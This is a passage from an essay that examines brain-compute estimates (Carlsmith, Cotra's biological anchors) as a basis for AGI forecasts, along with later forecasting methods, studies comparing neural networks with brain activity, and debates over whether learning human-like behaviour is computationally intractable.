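Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that is now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to do every cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He used four methods:

| Method | What it starts from | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Impulses arriving at synapses, and whether each neuron fires | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
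| Functional | A program that does the job of one part, such as the retina | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on the program |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply and the least energy that erasing information can take | No more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Communication | How much information moves around the brain | 10<sup>14</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, very roughly |

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. A brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Together, the synapses therefore receive 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> impulses per second. In the simplest model, each impulse adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. He allows up to 100 FLOP per impulse in case the details this model omits matter, which raises the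 top of the range to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

He uses a firing rate at least 200 times lower than the one in Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, mainly because impulses use so much energy. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 impulses a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. For 100 billion neurons, a simple model that takes 13 FLOP for each millisecond needs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, solved ten times a millisecond, need about 10<sup>17</sup>. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to copy a single neuron, and using a network like that for every neuron would bring the total to about 10<sup>21</sup>. Carlsmith gives that result little weight, because a smaller network might be good enough. He also guesses that the computation needed for learning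 falls within his range and that slower signals, such as neuropeptides, add little. Some of the experts he spoke to disagreed.

Counting a machine's parts can lead to far too high an estimate of its computing power. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100 chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP for each transistor at each tick and conclude that it does 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can really do. Neuroscientists may not understand neurons well enough to avoid a similar error.

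The functional method has the opposite difficulty, which is deciding what task the brain tissue performs. Artificial networks that predict the impulses leaving the retina need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. The gap exists partly because predicting every impulse is harder than finding edges. Nobody knows which of these tasks the rest of the brain depends on.

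The limit method uses Landauer's principle from physics, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. An ordinary FLOP erases several bits, so the same power would allow fewer FLOPs than erasures. This is not a strict limit on the brain's computing, because the brain doesn't do ordinary FLOPs and a machine can in theory compute while erasing very little.

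Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with a chance of under 10 per cent that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup>. These figures estimate what would be enough, and he doesn't call 10<sup>15</sup> the brain's "equivalent". Similarly, an engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge, but the bridge isn't equivalent to any number of bricks, and a clever design might need fewer.

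If Carlsmith is right, computers passed the brain's speed some time ago. The Fugaku supercomputer could already do 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s in 2020. But a machine would also need enough memory. If each synapse stores about one byte, holding the brain's memory alone would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100 GPUs. People would also need the right software, and Carlsmith didn't try to estimate how hard that would be to create.

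### Cotra's biological anchors

In machine learning, engineers produce software by training it, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games against itself during training. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work to estimate when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI". In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a plain summary of Cotra's 2020 draft report, Holden Karnofsky defines this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Such AI needn't be able to do everything people can, so it isn't quite the same as AGI.

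Cotra didn't know how much computing the training would take, so she made six guesses from biology, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. They are of four kinds:

- **Lifetime.** Training takes as much computing as a human brain does from birth to the age of 32.
- **Neural network.** The finished system takes about as much computing to run as a brain does. Trends in machine learning then show how many examples a network of that size needs. There are three versions of this guess, because the system may need a short, medium or long stretch of experience to find out whether a change has made it better or worse.
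- **Genome.** The system has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, which is less than a billion, but each example takes a very long stretch of experience.
- **Evolution.** Training takes as much computing as all the nervous systems in the history of life, back to the first neurons.

The estimates from the neural network anchors depend heavily on how much experience the system needs for each training example. If it can learn from one second at a time, each example takes one second of running it. An example requires about 30 million times as much computation if the system has to run for a year to find out whether a plan worked.

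To get a date, Cotra gave each guess a weight. The three neural network versions got 65 per cent between them, the genome and evolution anchors 10 per cent each, and the lifetime anchor 5 per cent. The other 10 per cent covered the possibility that all six were too low. She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing required, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much more companies would spend on it. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the total weight on the amounts of computing that someone could afford by then.

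According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median estimate to 2040.

### A lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. Thirty-two years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure:

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

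Epoch AI, which tracks the computing that goes into AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. It estimates about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. Both are well over the lifetime figure, and neither model is AGI on most definitions. The comparison depends on the figure for the brain:

| FLOP/s for the brain | FLOP in 32 years | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
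|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 20 | 500 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Anyone who expected AGI as soon as a training run used as much computing as a brain does in a human lifetime was wrong, unless the brain does far more computing than Carlsmith thinks likely. Defenders of the method can reply that Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. A low weight makes sense because a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped to learn quickly, and the lifetime figure leaves out the computing that shaped it.

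They can also reply that a lifetime of computing was only supposed to be enough with the right software. This may be true, but it makes the anchor useless for predicting dates. Any training run that falls short can be blamed on the wrong software, and the anchor can't be used to predict when somebody will find the right software. It might still serve as a rough minimum for methods like today's, which learn much less from each example than people do.

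### Why the date moved

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked back at Cotra's forecast in 2026 and found that her biggest mistake was in estimating how quickly researchers would find algorithms that need less computing, not in anything about brains. Her main evidence was a study of image-classifying programs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed progress towards transformative AI would be slower, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

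In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Two years later, John Crox compared both models with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown about 10.7-fold a year. At the faster rate, a trillionfold increase takes about 12 years instead of about 22. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

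These growth rates also limit how much the figure for the brain affects the date. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and Carlsmith's central figure is 100 times too low, the lifetime anchor's date would be only about two years later, or about four at the slower rate. The neural network anchors' dates would move further, because a larger network also needs more training examples. If growth stalled, however, the same error could delay the date by decades. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly repackaged the assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper.

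Astral Codex Ten argues that the model's structure has held up well and that 2030 fits what many people now expect. Agreement on the date is a weak test because it only compares one forecast with others. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether the corrected date is right, and the article leaves open the possibility that the anchors worked by luck.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks it is a mistake to forecast AGI from the brain's computing power. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) uses imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988, to argue that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one will need from how much the other has. For example, nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, the power the brain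 uses.

Yudkowsky argued that the timing of AGI depends on how much computing it takes with the methods known at the time, which nobody can work out from a brain. Birds were evidence that flying machines were possible, but nobody could have predicted the year of the first one from a bird's weight or energy use. He also expected researchers to discover better methods long before they could afford the computing in Cotra's larger anchors, so he thought her dates were too late as well as badly founded.

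One reply is that the anchors are meant to set a latest date for AGI, not to predict exactly when it will arrive. If today's methods would work with enough computing, and someone can afford that much by 2050, then a better method can only make AGI arrive sooner. Karnofsky's summary makes the related point that if growth continues, even some of the extreme amounts of computing will probably become affordable this century, and that this doesn't depend on getting every estimate right.

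The reply is reasonable, but an upper limit is only useful if it is firm. People who don't know how to build AGI might waste more computation than biology did. Even the evolution anchor may be too low, as *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues, because it counts the computation done by animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A company that trains a model on text needs almost no computation to get its data. Rerunning evolution would require simulating surroundings rich enough to make intelligence useful, which could take more computation than simulating the brains. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the nervous systems alone for a billion years of evolution would take between about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP.

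Events since 2021 partly favour each side. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI has improved mainly through more computing and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed, and that the new kind of method Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. But Yudkowsky was probably right that Cotra's estimate of 2052 was too late. Larger training runs have shown that more computing makes AI better, which he could accept, but not that AI becomes general when its computing reaches an amount derived from biology.

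### What forecasters use now

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project use the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up coding, and AI companies' revenue. The task lengths come from METR, which tests AI systems. METR gives a system a "time horizon" of one hour if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

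The AI Futures team guessed that AI would start seriously speeding up its own development once it could do tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. Suppose the best system can do tasks that take people 16 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. Reaching 160 hours, or four working weeks, would take a little over three doublings, or about 13 months. If AI had to manage 1,600-hour tasks instead, getting there would take about another 13 months.

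This forecast has the same two parts as Cotra's, a rate of growth and a finish line. Forecasters can measure the rate more directly than she could, although METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The finish line is still a guess. Most of METR's tasks also involve software, so a long horizon on them doesn't show that a system can do the full range of human intellectual work.

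Cotra also used the word "horizon", but she meant how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to a system helped. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts during training, yet it can still learn to do a task that takes hours. So METR's results don't directly show which of her neural network anchors was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. In its June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming that it will, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI in the survey, a system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' date is close to Cotra's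 original 2052, but that doesn't confirm her method, because her report was about a different milestone and the experts were free to use any reasoning, including her anchors.

These forecasts still compare machines with people, but METR uses the time people take to do tasks, and the survey uses how well professionals do their jobs. Neither comparison requires an estimate of how many operations a neuron performs. Cotra's estimates of growth in computing remain useful because training has so far depended on that growth. If companies ran short of money or electricity for larger training runs, forecasters would have reason to expect slower progress, whatever the brain's computing power.

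## Do today's neural networks support the comparison or make it unnecessary?

The AI systems that forecasters now track are artificial neural networks, which take their name and part of their design from the brain. If these networks work like brains, their success is some evidence that brains compute. If they don't, engineers may be able to build intelligent machines without settling any question about the brain.

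### What engineers took from the brain

McCulloch and Pitts's simplified neurons had fixed wiring. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that brains learn by strengthening the connections they use. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) describes how this idea inspired the perceptron, a learning machine that the US Navy unveiled in 1958. Each connection had a weight, a number that determined how much its input counted, and the machine adjusted these weights according to whether its predictions were right.

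Arranging units in layers also has a biological source. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that a cat's visual system passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in photographs, use a simplified version of this arrangement. Their first layers detect edges, and later layers detect larger patterns such as ears and faces.

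Engineers left out most of the brain's other features. The units in an ordinary network pass on numbers instead of firing impulses, and a network has only a few kinds of unit, while a brain has many kinds of cell. Ordinary networks also lack neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through whole regions of the brain and change how those regions work for seconds or minutes. Some of these features may be worth adding. In preliminary work from 2024, Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University found that networks learned better when their units fired at different rates.

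Engineers train most networks by backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Backpropagation didn't come directly from neuroscience, and nobody has found a process in the brain that does the same job. One obstacle to the brain using backpropagation is that it sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward, whereas most synapses pass signals in only one direction. In 2016 Lillicrap and three colleagues showed that a network can still learn if the errors return through fixed random weights, so a brain might manage with a less exact method.

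Language models use transformers, a type of network that resembles a brain even less. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers have no internal dynamics and can't tell time. A transformer processes a whole passage at once, while a listener's brain processes one word after another and keeps changing between words.

### Predicting brain activity from a network

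Despite these differences, a network's internal activity can predict a brain's. Researchers give a person and a network the same pictures or text, and usually record the person's brain with fMRI, a scan that tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, they look for a weighted sum of the network's activity that matches the recording. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the researchers fitted the weights on eight of nine recording runs, predicted the ninth, and repeated this with each run in turn. A voxel's score was the correlation between its predicted and recorded activity, using the language model layer that predicted that voxel best.

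Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score, because a brain responds slightly differently each time it sees the same picture, and the scanner makes errors too. The best possible score is called the noise ceiling. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) estimates it from how consistently each voxel responds to repeats of the same picture. If the pictures account for 40 per cent of the variation in a voxel's activity, a model that explains 20 per cent is halfway to the ceiling. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) instead estimates the ceiling from how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's.

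In a well-known 2014 study, Daniel Yamins and colleagues recorded from the part of a monkey's visual cortex that responds to whole objects and compared the responses with a neural network. They had trained the network to recognise objects, but not to do so as a monkey does. Its best layer explained about 49 per cent of the variation in the recorded responses that any model could have explained.

Newer networks do better. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of vision models with fMRI recordings of people watching short videos. In almost every region tested, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as recordings from other people's brains did. Noise in those recordings makes them worse predictors, so the result doesn't mean that a network is more humanlike than another human. The highest scores went to V-JEPA 2, a family of networks from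 Meta that learn from videos by predicting hidden parts.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted brain activity. On fMRI recordings of people reading sentences, the best model came close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling. But that ceiling was a correlation of only about 0.32, so even a perfect model would have explained about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

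Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that predicted the next word better were better at predicting brain activity. They suggested that the brain's language system might be built for prediction too. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that in Chinese, English and French, the middle layers of a language model predicted brain activity best, even though next-word prediction kept improving up to the last layer. A measure of how much each layer compresses information didn't match how well the layer predicted brain activity either. This study compared layers within models rather than one model with another, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding, but it suggests that something other than prediction explains much of the similarity between models and the brain.

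### Does prediction show a shared mechanism?

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that a good score does not show that a network sees the way people do. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs. A cat has both a cat's shape and fur, so a network that recognises fur could predict the activity of a brain that recognises shape.

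To find out which feature a system uses to recognise objects, an experimenter has to separate features that normally occur together. Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this in 2019 with pictures that gave one object the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the surface, they matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time. For a standard network trained on photographs, the figure was 22 per cent. Bowers and colleagues thought that researchers should rely on experiments like this, which change one thing at a time, and that networks did badly on most of them.

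*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different networks scored about equally well, so the score can't show which of them is most like a brain. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) used brain recordings from eight people looking at the same photographs. It separated the visual cortex's response into patterns that recur when a person sees a picture again, then checked which of them a network or another person's brain could predict. A single score combines all these patterns, so it can hide a network's failure to predict one of them if the network predicts others well.

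Several neuroscientists, including Kording, Doerig and Richards, replied to Bowers that neural networks are "not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses". On this view, the failure of one network is a reason to try another. Geirhos and colleagues had already retrained their network on pictures with misleading surfaces, and it then went by shape 81 per cent of the time. In 2023 a much larger network from Google reached 87 per cent. The first network therefore failed partly because of its training, and reducing the failure didn't require a different kind of unit.

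Researchers can also use networks to make predictions that are less likely to be right by chance. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that should strongly increase or reduce activity in the brain's language areas. They then scanned new volunteers, whose brains responded largely as predicted.

This is better evidence than a score on more of the same data, but it doesn't show that the model and the brain take the same steps. Nineteenth-century machines predicted the tides by using wheels and pulleys to add up regular waves, though the sea doesn't produce tides that way. The studies do suggest that networks and brains pick out many of the same features of pictures and sentences. This gives some support to computational models of the brain, but not to the claim that a brain is a transformer.

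### Judging machines by what they do

A case for machine intelligence can also start from what machines already do. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. If networks unlike brains can do hard intellectual work, that work doesn't require copying the brain.

Mathematics is the clearest example. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

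Machines have done less well at research when the problem is less precisely defined. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to measure how good machines are at research, but they show why a high exam score isn't enough to establish AGI.

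Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument from test scores altogether. They say that prominent tests are unreliable because training data may include the questions, the tests contain mistakes, and companies optimise their systems to score well on them. Some of this is clearly true. In June 2026, Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath. But training data couldn't have included the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, because they were new. The objections are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but they don't account for every success.

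The brain shows that a physical object can have general intelligence, but not that engineers can build such an object. Test results show what current neural networks can do, but someone who infers AGI from them has to assume that progress will extend to abilities machines still lack.

### LeCun on language models

At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that language models will never achieve humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is needed (Fortune, 2026).

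One of LeCun's reasons is that text contains too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of the time had received from text. Children may have a richer source of data, but quantity can't matter most, because people blind from birth grow up just as intelligent.

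He has also argued that language models go wrong because they write one word at a time. If each word had a 1 per cent chance of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of 100 words would stay on course only 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>), and one of 1,000 words almost never. The calculation holds only if errors are independent and cannot be corrected. But current models can notice a mistake and go back, and they solve problems whose working runs to many thousands of words.

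LeCun's doubts about language models are narrower than Dreyfus's doubts about digital computers, since LeCun expects other neural networks to succeed. He wants systems that learn to predict how the world will change, and V-JEPA 2, which he helped develop, is a step in that direction. If he is right, AGI will take longer than companies that rely on language models expect, but it will still be possible.

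### Van Rooij's proof

People who expect AGI from neural networks sometimes appeal to universal approximation theorems, according to which, roughly, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that no training method could, in any realistic amount of time, find a program that behaves like a person.

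They imagine an engineer who collects examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it, and *n* is the number of binary digits it takes to describe a situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation *s*. From these examples, the engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that meets this condition:

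probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B<sub>s</sub>* ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour by guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The required improvement, ε(*n*), may shrink as situations get more complex, though not too quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they make it easier than real engineering in several ways:

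- The examples are a fair sample of human behaviour and contain no errors.
- The engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
- At least one suitable program exists.
- The method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof compares AI-by-Learning with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here someone receives strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, which means, on a standard assumption in computer science, that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time. The argument then runs:

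1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Run it on the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings.
4. If the program does better than chance, the labels are predictable. If repeated attempts all fail, they almost certainly aren't.
5. So the method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible.
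6. So no fast method solves AI-by-Learning.

The number of steps needed to solve an intractable problem can grow exponentially with the size of the input. A method that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for a situation described by *n* digits takes about 1,000 steps for 10 digits and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 digits.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be computation, but they dispute the step from "possible in principle" to "achievable in practice". They quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They are right that this step needs its own argument. A universal computer could run a brain's program if someone supplied it, but being able to run the program is different from knowing how to find it. They also conclude that current AI systems are "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

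### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof fails because it uses one symbol for two different things (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). The symbol first stands for the pattern of situations and behaviours found in people, but in the proof it stands for any pattern that a computer can sample from quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are hard to learn.

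Human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player, for example, nearly always makes a legal move, so a learner can ignore most conceivable behaviour. Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with "labels for photographs" in place of "human behaviour". Yet networks have classified those photographs well since 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

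Learning methods also differ in their inductive biases, the kinds of pattern they learn most easily. A convolutional network applies the same feature detectors to every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame. A proof against AGI would have to show that no learning method has biases suited to learning human behaviour.

Van Rooij and colleagues might respond that people can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, including ones that produce unlearnable patterns. For example, someone could encrypt messages with a secret key, and no program could learn to predict the result from the messages alone. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. He also says that failing to guess a secret key wouldn't be an interesting limit on AI, since another person couldn't guess it either.

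Training networks shows a similar gap between theory and practice. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's proof that, in the worst case, finding the right weights is intractable even for a network with two hidden units and one output. Engineers can still train networks with billions of weights because the problems they care about are not the worst cases.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Language models predict people's next words far better than chance, which suggests that at least this part of human behaviour isn't a worst case. Their success doesn't refute the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

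Even a repaired proof would not rule out building AGI another way. AI-by-Learning requires a program that behaves like a person, but AGI only has to do the work that people do. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without imitating human games, and a program can similarly learn mathematics by attempting proofs and checking whether they are valid.
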